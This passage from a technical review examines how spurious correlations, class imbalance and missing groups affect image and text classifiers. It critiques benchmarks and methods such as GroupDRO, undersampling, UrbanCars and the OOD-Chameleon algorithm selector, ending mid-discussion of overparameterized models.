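A large r means that the core numbers are noisier than the spurious ones. For example, if y and a take the values −1 and 1, σ_c is 10 and σ_a is 1, then r is 100. The sign of one core number gives the right label about 54% of the time, while the sign of one spurious number gives the right attribute 84% of the time. With 100 numbers of each kind, the signs of their averages are right 84% and practically 100% of the time. Availability alone therefore does not determine difficulty, and Jiang and Teney vary d separately. They set r to 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so the synthetic tasks never include a spurious feature that is noisier than the core feature.

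Photographs and comments have no such variances to set, so Jiang and Teney vary availability through their eight pairs of label and attribute, four from CelebA and four from CivilComments. To put a number on each task, they use a pretrained network that turns every example into a point in a space with many dimensions, called its embedding. They find the centre of the points with each label value and the average distance l_y of those points from it, then do the same for each attribute value to get l_a. Their proxy for availability is:

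r = Σ_y l_y / Σ_a l_a

If examples with the same attribute lie closer together than examples with the same label, r is above 1 and the attribute counts as the more available feature. The proxy needs no training run on the task. It depends on the pretrained network, which is appropriate because a feature that is easy for one network may be hard for another.

However, the proxy also depends on the strength of the correlation. If label and attribute always agree, the examples with label 1 are the examples with attribute 1, so the two clusterings are identical. The distances are then equal, and r is 1 whether the feature is obvious or obscure. The same happens if label and attribute never agree, because only the names of the clusters change.

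A simple model shows what happens in between. Let label and attribute be balanced, and let them shift an example's embedding in two perpendicular directions, by u and v either way. If all other differences between examples add a typical distance s, then r is roughly:

r ≈ √[(s² + k·v²) / (s² + k·u²)], with k = 4·d_sc·(1 − d_sc)

With u = 1, v = 2 and s² = 5, r is 1.22 at a d_sc of 0.5, 1.10 at 0.9 and 1.01 at 0.99. The feature is the same in all three cases, but it appears less available as the correlation grows, even though it becomes more useful for predicting the label. If pose, lighting and background dominate the distances, r stays near 1 at every d_sc, and with s² = 100 it would not exceed 1.02.

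Small groups can distort the proxy in the other direction. When only two examples have one of the attribute values, their centre lies halfway between them, and their average distance from it is about 30% too short. If the other distances are equal, r rises to about 1.17 because that value is rare. Jiang and Teney write that MetaShift and Colored-MNIST each provide only one availability, since each has one pair of label and attribute. But by their formula, availability would still change from task to task with the degrees of shift.

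A better measure of the feature would not depend on the proportions. With access to the source dataset, one could calculate r once for each pair and network on a balanced sample and reuse it for all tasks with that pair. If only the training set is available, one could weight the four groups equally when calculating centres and distances, provided none is empty or tiny. Jiang and Teney mostly train a linear classifier on the embeddings, so another option is to compare how accurately such a classifier predicts the attribute and the label on balanced data. This would also detect a feature that is perfectly clear in one direction of the embedding but adds little to the distances.

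None of these measures would make the pairs differ only in availability. Replacing *Black Hair* and *Male* with *Oval Face* and *High Cheekbones* also swaps an attribute on which annotators almost always agree for one on which they agree no better than chance, and it changes which unlabelled features occur with the attributes.

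## How methods fare under single and combined shifts

Jiang and Teney mix shifts in a training set by setting several degrees of shift for one pair of label and attribute, while Jeon and colleagues apply each shift to a different attribute.

With one pair, all the shifts act on the same four groups, so their strengths are easy to compare. The table shows three training sets of 1,000 examples each. In each set, one degree is 0.99 and the other two are 0.5.

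| Degree set to 0.99 | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | G₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_sc | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 |
| d_ls | 495 | 5 | 495 | 5 |
| d_cs | 495 | 495 | 5 | 5 |

Each training set has two groups of 495 examples and two groups of 5, and the small groups make up half of a balanced test set. If all groups are about equally hard to classify, a difference in error between training sets depends on which groups are scarce, because the degree of scarcity is the same in each. Shifts on different attributes have no such common scale, so it is hard to say whether a 99% correlation with hair colour is stronger or weaker than a missing hair style.

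Waterbirds mixes shifts on one pair of attributes, bird type and background, since the background usually matches the bird and most of the birds are landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes two shortcuts, which are always answering "landbird" (right for 78% of the training images) and going by the background (right for 95%). Early in training, the model gave the same answer for every image, but its test predictions depended more on the background. The paper also reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label grows, whereas Jiang and Teney's distance-based proxy moves towards 1.

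### One shift at a time

Wiles and colleagues studied single shifts, each on one label-attribute pair. The 19 methods they tested include several network architectures, pretraining, and image alterations (augmentation). Others make a network's internal representation independent of the attribute (domain generalization) or adapt training to difficult examples. The table shows which methods improved most consistently on the ResNet baseline, averaged over six datasets.

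| Shift | Best on average | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | pretraining, ImageNet augmentation |
| Low-data drift | pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain generalization methods |
| Unseen data shift | pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | CycleGAN, DANN, other hand-designed alterations |

Pretraining means training the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before training it on the task. ImageNet augmentation consists of random crops and colour changes. DANN trains a second network to predict the attribute from the main network's internal representation, and penalizes the main network when the prediction is correct.

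Wiles and colleagues trained CycleGAN, an image generator, to change an attribute, for example to turn a red heart blue. For every training image, they picked an attribute value at random and had the generator apply it. Colour then no longer predicts shape, which explains why this method did best against spurious correlation. But it needs attribute annotations, and the generator has to learn to change the colour without changing the shape, which is probably hardest when each shape almost always has the same colour.

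Results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on the four datasets of drawn shapes and simple objects. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from five hospitals, augmentation or DANN did best. On iWildCam, the camera-trap photographs, a vision transformer (ViT) and a simple network with no image-specific design did best, though both did poorly elsewhere. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on the tissue slides. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three.

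Results also depended on which property served as the label. Wiles and colleagues found that methods differed in accuracy when classifying dSprites drawings by shape with one colour missing from training, but all were almost perfectly accurate when colour was the label and some shapes were missing.

Some of the inconsistency between datasets may arise because the shifts were not equally severe. The training data lacked one of three colours in dSprites, eight of ten in Shapes3D (rendered objects in a room) and 14 of 18 viewing angles in SmallNORB (photographs of toys). A method could do well on dSprites and badly on SmallNORB because it works when the gaps are small but not when they are large.

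Wiles and colleagues found that adding random label errors in the low-data setting left the ranking of methods roughly unchanged, whereas shrinking the training set changed it.

### Shifts on several attributes at once

Jeon and colleagues tested three single shifts and all four ways of combining them. Applying these seven types of shift to different attributes gives 33 training sets for each of five datasets, or 165 pairs of training and test data. The last column of the table shows the balanced test accuracy of a model that uses only the attributes, not the feature that defines the label.

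| Dataset | Label values | Attributes that carry the shifts | Training examples, spurious correlation only | Test examples | Accuracy from attributes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 3 shapes | object colour, background colour, size | 1,091 | 810 | 33% |
| Shapes3D | 4 shapes | object colour, background colour, size | 65 | 1,280 | 25% |
| SmallNORB | 5 kinds of toy | viewing angle, lighting, elevation | 127 | 3,125 | 20% |
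| CelebA | 2 genders | hair colour, smiling, hair style | 227 | 800 | 50% |
| DeepFashion | 2 kinds of garment | pattern, sleeve, fabric | 97 | 80 | 50% |

The comparison covers 26 methods, including six image-and-text models used without further training. The next table gives the accuracy of ten of the others, averaged over all five datasets and all shifts. ResNet18 is the standard network that the other training methods build on.

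| Method | From scratch (%) | Pretrained (%) | Difference from ResNet18, scratch | Difference from ResNet18, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | – | – |
| ResNet50 (larger network) | 60.1 | 82.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 49.6 | 78.5 | −12.9 | −3.0 |
| ImageNet augmentation | 69.3 | 80.6 | +6.8 | −1.0 |
| RandAugment (random sets of alterations) | 71.5 | 85.3 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
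| AutoAugment (preset lists of alterations) | 69.7 | 85.9 | +7.2 | +4.3 |
| L2D (learned changes of style) | 66.4 | 82.6 | +4.0 | +1.1 |
| PnD (detects and removes spurious correlations) | 68.2 | 77.7 | +5.7 | −3.9 |
| GroupDRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| IRM (penalizes features that behave inconsistently) | 59.8 | 80.3 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

Pretraining raised the accuracy of ResNet18 by 19 points, more than any training method did, but it also removed many of the other gains. Of the 16 methods in the full comparison, not counting architectures and ready-made models, ten beat ResNet18 when trained from scratch but only six did with pretraining, one of them by 0.03 points. PnD went from a clear gain to a clear loss. The results from scratch are therefore of little use to someone who can start from a pretrained network.

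GroupDRO's small effect is consistent with the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA. They measured worst-group accuracy, while Jeon and colleagues report average accuracy, which can stay the same when a method helps one group at the expense of another. Also, 21 of the 33 training sets for each dataset have no examples of some attribute value, and GroupDRO cannot give more weight to groups that are absent.

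On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts grew. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen data shift and then low-data drift. Spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two combined. But once a training set had a spurious correlation, adding low-data drift or unseen data shift hardly lowered accuracy further.

### Why the extra shifts may have added so little

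Jeon and colleagues conclude that the hardest shift dominates the others, but their design does not rule out other explanations, such as a floor on accuracy. A CelebA model that identifies gender only by hair colour is right for 50% of a balanced test set. Such a model is still right for 50% if the training set also has few smiling people, because smiling does not predict gender either. The finding is stronger evidence of how shifts interact if accuracy under spurious correlation alone was well above the floor.

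Using only 1% counterexamples makes the floor easier to reach. In a CelebA training set of 227 photographs, 1% is two or three photographs, and in the Shapes3D set of 65 images it is less than one. Jeon and colleagues set aside 15% of the CelebA photographs, about 34, for validation, and these will often include no counterexamples. They chose each method's settings by accuracy on this validation set, where a model that relies on hair colour would score almost perfectly, so the tuning gave no advantage to settings that made a model learn gender.

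A simple model shows how a severe correlation can hide the effect of another shift. In the model of Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a core feature points to the right label with probability p, and each spurious feature j agrees with the label with probability ρⱼ. If the features are independent among examples with the same label, logistic regression (a classifier that adds up weighted evidence) learns to give each one its log-odds:

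λ(u) = log(u / (1 − u))

For an example whose core feature is correct, the margin is:

margin = λ(p) + Σ λ(ρⱼ) over features that agree − Σ λ(ρⱼ) over features that disagree

The classifier is right when the margin is positive. If a share π of the examples has one label, the margin falls by |λ(π)| for the rarer label and rises by the same amount for the more common one.

The table applies this to one label-attribute pair with p = 0.95 and a label split of either 50 to 50 or 80 to 20. The margin is always positive in the groups where the attribute agrees with the label.

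| Training set | Margin, rare label, attribute disagrees | Margin, common label, attribute disagrees | Groups classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4 of 4 |
| 80:20 labels | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4 of 4 |
| Agreement of 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 of 4 |
| Agreement of 0.85 and 80:20 labels | −0.2 | 2.6 | 3 of 4 |
| Agreement of 0.99 | −1.7 | −1.7 | 2 of 4 |
| Agreement of 0.99 and 80:20 labels | −3.0 | −0.3 | 2 of 4 |

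At an agreement of 0.85, neither shift does harm alone, but together they make the classifier fail on one group. At 0.99, the correlation alone makes it fail on two groups, and adding the label imbalance changes nothing. Someone who tested only the stronger correlation would therefore conclude that adding label imbalance to a correlation is harmless. If the labels were split 90:10 at 0.99, the imbalance would raise balanced accuracy from 50% to 75%, because the classifier's preference for the more common label would correct its predictions on one of the failing groups.

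The example shows why Jeon and colleagues would need to repeat the comparison with other proportions of counterexamples, such as 10% or 20%, before concluding that spurious correlation dominates in general. It does not directly describe their experiments, because their additional shifts affect other attributes and not the label.

Comparisons of methods also seem to depend on the strength of the correlation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often two properties occurred together in training and reversed the link in the test set. On Morpho-MNIST, a set of deformed handwritten digits, no method was much better than ordinary training when up to 85% of the images with one property also had the other. At 95%, most methods gained roughly 5 to 10 points of AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.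 The differences between methods grew further at 98%. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. A ranking of methods at 1% counterexamples may therefore be a poor guide to milder correlations, where there may be nothing to gain over ordinary training.

The claim also rests on few datasets. Jeon and colleagues compared the shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets equally large. This was the right decision because their SmallNORB sets contain 127 images for spurious correlation and 1,600 for low-data drift, so spurious correlation would look harder partly because it had less data. But it limits the comparison mainly to one dataset of drawings and one of photographs. They repeated the CelebA experiments with about 114 and 340 photographs and found similar trends, although even the largest sets had only three or four counterexamples.

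### Does a method that helps with one shift help with others?

Jeon and colleagues say that a method that improves on the baseline under one shift usually does so under others, even if it was designed for only one. Wiles and colleagues found that the best method changed with the shift and the dataset. These findings are partly compatible, because a method can improve on the baseline under every shift without being the best under any of them. Both studies also found that pretraining and hand-designed alterations help with all three single shifts on average.

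Jeon and colleagues average their results over five datasets, which can hide the reversals that Wiles and colleagues saw between individual datasets. If random colour changes help on four datasets and hurt on the fifth, they still look dependable in the average.

A more serious problem is that a method can look robust to every shift because it helps with small training sets in general. Jeon and colleagues also trained on evenly mixed data without any shift, and all the augmentation methods improved ResNet18 there too. A network trained from scratch on 227 photographs has few faces to learn from, and altered copies add variety whether or not the groups are balanced. Measuring how much a method helps with the shift itself would require subtracting its gain on evenly mixed data from its gain under the shift.

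The two studies seem to disagree about small training sets. Hand-designed augmentations did poorly when Wiles and colleagues used little training data, but they did best in the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, whose training sets are mostly tiny. The baselines may partly explain this, because Wiles and colleagues already sampled under-represented data more often when training their baseline ResNets, which left less for augmentation to improve. The datasets also differ, and neither study isolates the cause.

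### Several spurious correlations in one dataset

Jeon and colleagues deliberately left out combinations in which the same kind of shift affects several attributes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study two spurious correlations at once. The label is whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow, beside it. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

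They trained a ResNet-50 with several methods, giving some the background labels, the object labels or both. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated from their reported overall accuracies and gaps.

| Training | Labels used | Both match | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 99.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO | both | 92.4 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
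| GroupDRO | background | 97.8 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO | object | 97.5 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Undersampling | both | 71.4 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Undersampling | background | 94.5 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Undersampling | object | 96.3 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |

ERM's accuracy falls by 13 to 17 points when one feature is misleading and by 71 when both are. A second spurious correlation can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, unlike the additional shifts in the experiments of Jeon and colleagues. Undersampling with both sets of labels more than doubles accuracy when both features are misleading and makes accuracy similar in all four cases, but it lowers accuracy in the other three by 16 to 28 points. If the two car types are equally common, it keeps only 1% of the training images, compared with 10% when using one set of labels.

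When a method used only the background labels, accuracy fell on images with an unusual object, and when it used only the object labels, accuracy fell on images with an unusual background. Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on the other, which they compare to the game Whac-A-Mole.

Alavi's model offers a different explanation. Suppose p is 0.9, and background and object each agree with the label 95% of the time. For a car with the usual background and an unusual object, the two spurious features cancel out, leaving a margin of 2.2, and the classifier is right. If training removes the influence of the background, the margin becomes 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong. It gives the object the same weight as before, but the background no longer offsets it. When both features are unusual, the margin improves from −3.7 to −0.7, so the worst case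 gets better even though one group gets worse.

The UrbanCars results fit this in several ways. Every partial remedy in the table improved accuracy when both features were unusual. After undersampling with the background labels, accuracy with an unusual object was almost the same for both kinds of background (56.2% and 56.8%), as expected if the background no longer mattered.

To check whether reliance itself increased, we can change one feature and average the loss of accuracy over both values of the other. For the object, this loss is 33 points with ERM and, when background labels are used, 41 with GroupDRO and 38 with undersampling. For the background, it is 37 points with ERM and, when object labels are used, 44 with GroupDRO and 64 with undersampling. In three of the four cases, reliance on the remaining shortcut rose by only 4 to 7 points, much less than the drop in the affected group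 suggests. The exception is undersampling with object labels, for which Li and colleagues' description is right.

In Alavi's simulations of the simple model, 99.4% of the accuracy changes went in the predicted direction. This result depends on removing a shortcut from every training example. When the simulation altered only half of the examples, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on images.

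Methods that have to guess the shortcut labels can also reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a model briefly, then gives more weight to the examples it misclassified. In UrbanCars, ordinary training picks up the background first. After one pass through the data, the model's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the first model was trained for one pass, JTT reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, it instead raised the background gap to 23.3 and reduced the object gap to 5.3.

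Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image and combines their outputs. It reduced the gap for images where both features are unusual from 69.2 to 5.9 points. The method doesn't need a label for each image, but someone has to know in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter.

Altering images can also fail when the edit changes the feature that defines the label. With p = 0.95 and every shortcut covered, the classifier in Alavi's model still works when up to half of the edited examples contain such errors. If one shortcut with an agreement of 0.85 is left uncovered, the limit falls to 11%. If the labels are also imbalanced 80:20, the classifier fails on one group even when every edit is correct.

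Adding a second shortcut does not always lower accuracy. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both. The networks relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. With both shortcuts present, accuracy on altered test images was between the results for each shortcut alone, apparently because the watermark reduced the network's reliance on the background. Alavi's model would not predict this, since it gives each feature a weight that does not depend on the others. Zhao and colleagues also tested their remedy, which hides random parts of the input from the network's attention, on language tasks, where known shortcuts include negation words and the number of words two sentences share.

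Large-scale pretraining does not remove the problem of multiple shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, an image-and-text model tested without any training on ImageNet, lost only 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons was 12 to 16 points higher when they had the watermark. Its training data also contain watermarked cartons. SWAG, which learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images, did much better on drawings and other renditions of objects than an ordinary network of the same design. However, one version of SWAG lost almost twice as much accuracy as the ordinary network when the background changed (10.4 points compared with 5.4).

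## Predicting the best training algorithm from the shift

If the best training method depends on the shift, someone with a lopsided dataset has to choose a method. Trying them all reveals the best one only if there is test data from the conditions in which the model will work, and people often have none. Jiang and Teney built their tasks to find out whether a classifier can choose the method in advance from a few numbers that describe the training set. They call this classifier, or selector, OOD-Chameleon (OOD stands for "out of distribution").

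### How the selector works

Each task gives the selector one training example. Jiang and Teney draw the task's training set and balanced test set, train a model with each of the five algorithms (ERM, GroupDRO, undersampling, oversampling and logit adjustment) and record each model's worst-group error. They then describe the training set by its three degrees of shift, the availability r of the spurious feature, the number of examples n and the number of input dimensions d. For photographs and comments, d depends only on the pretrained network and doesn't vary between tasks, so five numbers describe each training set.

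An algorithm counts as suitable for a task if its worst-group error Pₘ is within 5 percentage points of the lowest of the five:

Yₘ = 1 if Pₘ − min P ≤ 0.05, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the errors are 58% for ERM, 53% for GroupDRO, 52% for oversampling, 49% for undersampling and 55% for logit adjustment. Then GroupDRO, oversampling and undersampling are suitable, and the other two are not. The selector is a small neural network that outputs a probability qₘ for each algorithm. Its training minimizes the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, added up over the algorithms:

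−Σₘ [Yₘ log qₘ + (1 − Yₘ) log(1 − qₘ)]

For a new dataset, a researcher calculates the same descriptive numbers, finds the algorithm with the highest qₘ, and trains a model with only that algorithm.

The yes-or-no labels don't reflect small differences in error, many of which are noise. In the smallest CelebA tasks, each test group has 25 photographs, so one mistake changes the group's error by 4 points, and a difference of about one mistake falls within the threshold. When Jiang and Teney changed the threshold to 0, 2.5 or 10 points, the average error of the selected algorithms rose by less than 1 point.

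They also tried a regression variant, which takes a task description and the identity of one algorithm and predicts that algorithm's worst-group error. The researcher can then pick the algorithm with the lowest predicted error.

### The task collections

The 720 CelebA tasks combine 3 training-set sizes (200, 500 and 1,000), 4 pairs of label and attribute, and 60 settings of the degrees. Running five algorithms on each task produces 3,600 trained models for each pretrained network. The synthetic tasks follow the set-up that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). These tasks combine 7 sizes, 4 input dimensions, 6 availabilities and 55 settings of the degrees.

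| Source | Tasks | Label and attribute | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9,240 | random numbers | training and evaluation |
| CelebA | 720 | four pairs, such as open mouth and lipstick | training and evaluation |
| MetaShift | 129 | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | evaluation |
| Colored-MNIST | 180 | digits 0–4 or 5–9, two colours | evaluation |
| OfficeHome | 100 | two objects, two picture styles | evaluation |
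| CivilComments | 720 | toxicity and one of four identities | training and evaluation |
| MultiNLI | 180 | relation between two sentences, negation | evaluation |

Jiang and Teney train separate selectors for synthetic data, images and text. In most of the image and text tasks, the five algorithms use linear probing, which means they train only a linear classifier on the output of a frozen network. The image networks are ResNet18 and CLIP, and the text networks are BERT and a version of BERT already trained on CivilComments.

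The paper's main text describes the evaluation tasks as having properties disjoint from those of the training tasks. But according to the appendix, the researchers split the CelebA tasks at random, using 576 to train the selector and 144 for evaluation. If every pair and size uses the same 60 settings, as the total of 720 suggests, each setting occurs in 12 tasks, and a random split would put about nine or ten of them in the training set. About 96% of the evaluation tasks would then match at least one training task in label, attribute and degrees, and differ from it only in size.

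The training and evaluation tasks also share photographs. Counting repeats, the 576 training tasks use about 490,000 photographs, more than twice as many as CelebA contains. If each photograph were equally likely to be drawn, about 90% of those in an evaluation task would also occur in a training task. Jiang and Teney don't mention setting any photographs aside for evaluation.

The selector can't memorise the photographs because it never receives them, but it does receive the availability, which differs between pairs and can roughly identify them. Good results on CelebA therefore show mainly that the selector can interpolate between closely spaced tasks. MetaShift, Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome are a stricter test because their pictures, labels and attributes are all new, although MetaShift and Colored-MNIST use the same sizes and the same method of choosing degrees as CelebA.

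### How much the selector gains

The table gives average worst-group error in percent. The best possible choice uses the algorithm with the lowest error on each task, which nobody could know in advance.

| Tasks and network | Best possible | Selector | Strongest fixed choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.8 (undersampling) | 53.4 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 36.3 | 39.1 | 41.4 (logit adjustment) | 45.4 |
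| MetaShift, ResNet18 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.1 (undersampling) | 43.1 |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 24.5 | 27.2 | 28.0 (logit adjustment) | 32.3 |

On CelebA with ResNet18, the selector's error is 5.7 points lower than that of a random choice but only 2.1 points lower than that of always undersampling. A perfect selector would beat undersampling by 4.9 points, so this one achieves a bit less than half of the possible gain. Its advantage over undersampling shrinks to about a point on the new pictures in MetaShift, where it gains 1.1 of a possible 3.7 points with ResNet18 and 0.8 of 3.5 with CLIP.

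The fixed choice in the table is made with hindsight, since it is the algorithm that did best on the evaluation tasks. Jiang and Teney also use a baseline without this advantage, "global best", which is the algorithm that did best on the selector's training tasks. Its error on CelebA with ResNet18 is 51.3%, which differs from the average error of each of the five algorithms and is 1.5 points worse than always undersampling. In the other three rows, it is 2.0 to 3.7 points worse than the strongest fixed choice. A small gain over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the selector is useful.

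| Tasks and network | Best possible | Selector | Global best | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear model | 19.0 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Colored-MNIST, ResNet18 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Colored-MNIST, CLIP | 13.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet18 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| OfficeHome, CLIP | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| CivilComments, BERT | 53.7 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
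| CivilComments, BERT trained on CivilComments | 19.4 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 23.5 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 55.9 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 67.1 |
| MultiNLI, BERT trained on CivilComments | 54.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |

On OfficeHome and Colored-MNIST, the selector beats the global best by 0.3 to 1.6 points. If the global best is as weak there as it is on MetaShift, a well-chosen fixed algorithm would match or beat the selector. The selector succeeds most clearly on the synthetic tasks, where it comes within 0.9 points of the best possible choice and beats the global best even with only about 200 training tasks.

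Jiang and Teney also report that the selected algorithm is suitable in 75.0% of the tasks on CelebA with ResNet18, compared with 28.5% for a random choice. These rates make the selector look more useful than the errors do, because a choice that misses the threshold by a fraction of a point counts the same as one that misses it by a lot. In the same tasks, a linear selector made a suitable choice 63.4% of the time and a nearest-neighbour selector, which copies the answer from the most similar known tasks, only 38.6%. Yet the nearest-neighbour selector had the slightly lower worst-group error (49.3% compared with 49.6%). The 14.5% rate for random choice on CivilComments with frozen BERT looks wrong, because at least one of the five algorithms is suitable by definition, so a random choice should succeed at least 20% of the time on average.

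To see what the degrees and the availability contribute, Jiang and Teney trained a selector on trivial properties such as the number of classes. Its error on CelebA with ResNet18 was 49.7%, about the same as always undersampling. Training on the full description instead lowered the error by 0.9 to 2.0 points in the four settings of the first table. On the synthetic tasks, removing the input dimension hurt the selector's performance most, followed by removing the availability and d_sc.

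The selector also worked on CelebA training sets larger than any in its own training data. With ResNet18, its choice was suitable in 81.7% of the tasks with 2,000 examples and 80.4% of those with 3,000. These results are hard to judge without the rate for a random choice at those sizes, because more algorithms would count as suitable if more data brings their performance closer together.

### Fine-tuning and average error

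Jiang and Teney repeated the CelebA experiment with fine-tuning, which updates the whole ResNet18 and not just the last layer. The regression variant had a slightly lower worst-group error than the selector (34.5% compared with 34.8%), but the difference is within the reported spread. It also made a suitable choice more often (73.6% compared with 67.8%). The best possible choice had an error of 32.3%. The comparison includes no fixed or random choice, so it doesn't show whether either version beats always undersampling with fine-tuning.

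Fine-tuning made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. Under linear probing, even choosing the best algorithm for every task left an error of 44.9%. Fine-tuning with the algorithms picked by the weaker of the two selectors gave an error 10 points lower.

The choice of algorithm also matters less for a user who cares about average performance. When Jiang and Teney trained and evaluated the selector on the average of the four group errors, its error was 35.1% on CelebA with ResNet18, compared with 35.7% for the global best, 36.6% for a random choice and 33.8% for the best possible choice. The five algorithms make a similar number of mistakes but distribute them differently over the groups.

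### Tasks on which every algorithm fails

On CivilComments with frozen BERT, the selector's worst-group error of 55.8% is about the level of guessing, and even the best possible choice of algorithm has an error of 53.7%. Random guessing would be wrong half the time in every group, but on test sets this small, the worst of four groups would show an error of about 57%, because the highest of four noisy rates is usually above their average. The selector is also at about the level of guessing on MultiNLI, where the best possible choice stays above 54% with both versions of BERT.

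Such tasks can still show that one algorithm is more biased than another. If the frozen network provides little information about toxicity, ordinary training will favour whatever is common in the training set, and the model will misclassify nearly all of one group. An algorithm trained on a handful of examples from every group is also wrong about half the time, but its errors are spread more evenly across groups. Its worst-group error is therefore lower, although neither model can detect toxic comments. The selector's 6.9-point gain over the global best may come mostly from choosing algorithms that spread their errors this way. It doesn't show that choosing the right algorithm yields a usable toxicity classifier.

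With the BERT model trained on CivilComments, the best choice has an error of 19.4%, so the tasks are solvable. But the choice matters much less, since a random one adds 4.1 points to the error instead of 12.9, and half of random choices are suitable. These errors may also be too low, because the model may have been trained on some of the comments in the tasks, with their labels. Jiang and Teney don't say whether they kept the two sets of comments separate.

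### The learned rules

The choices of a neural network with 100 hidden units are hard to interpret, so Jiang and Teney also trained decision trees, which choose an algorithm through a short series of yes-or-no tests on the descriptive numbers. A tree trained directly on the CelebA tasks did almost as well as the neural network, with a worst-group error of 48.1% for ResNet18 and 39.4% for CLIP. They then trained other trees to imitate the network's choices. To simplify the tests, they replaced each degree with its distance from 0.5.

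| Training set | Recommended algorithm |
|---|---|
| Severe shift, not too few examples | undersampling, in some cases GroupDRO |
| Severe shift, few examples | logit adjustment |
| Mild shift | ERM or oversampling |

"Few" here is relative to tasks with 200 to 1,000 examples. The written rules give the same conditions for undersampling and GroupDRO (a large enough training set and a large shift), so a user can't use them to choose between the two. The rules also simplify trees that differ between networks. In the trees trained directly on the tasks, the important numbers were n, d_ls and r for ResNet18 but d_sc, d_ls and r for CLIP.

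The trees imitate the neural network, so they describe the selector rather than the algorithms themselves. A tree that imitates the selector accurately also repeats its mistakes. On CelebA with ResNet18, a quarter of the selector's choices are unsuitable.

Jiang and Teney also tested the selector with estimated attributes. They clustered the examples of each label by their embeddings, treated the clusters as attribute values and recalculated the degrees and the availability. On CelebA, the share of suitable choices fell from 75.0% to 73.2% with ResNet18 and from 78.5% to 72.0% with CLIP. On MetaShift with ResNet18, it rose from 80.6% to 83.4%.

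This small loss is surprising because the clusters are found separately within each label, so their names don't match across labels. Swapping the names of the two clusters among the examples with label 1 changes d_sc to 1 − d_cs and d_cs to 1 − d_sc. A strong correlation with a balanced attribute then looks like a strong attribute imbalance without a correlation. Jiang and Teney describe no step that matches the names. If they used none, the selector probably depends more on how scarce the small groups are than on which kind of shift made them scarce. That would make sense, since the algorithms that use groups don't depend on the groups' names.

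The test doesn't show that the whole method works without attribute annotations, because every algorithm except ERM still needs them.

### Why undersampling can beat reweighting

The preference for undersampling under severe shifts agrees with earlier work. Undersampling is equivalent in expected loss to keeping all the data and giving rare examples more weight. Weighting each example by 1/p_g, where p_g is its group's share of the training set, makes every group count equally, and so does drawing equally from all groups. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) proves that upweighting and undersampling lead to the same optimal model for any distribution when only the last layer is retrained. However, the equivalence concerns the expected loss, and a model trained on a few hundred examples can behave quite differently.

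Sagawa and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. They trained networks of increasing width to recognize blond hair in CelebA, weighting each example by 1/p_g. The narrowest network could not fit all the training photographs and had a worst-group error of 25.6% on the test set. The widest networks fitted every photograph, and their worst-group error exceeded 60%. A wide network trained with undersampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although it used only 3.4% of the photographs. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the narrow network's 11.3%.

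Their explanation starts from models that are overparameterized, meaning that they have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly and nothing restrains its weights, training with the logistic loss leads to the classifier with the largest margin:

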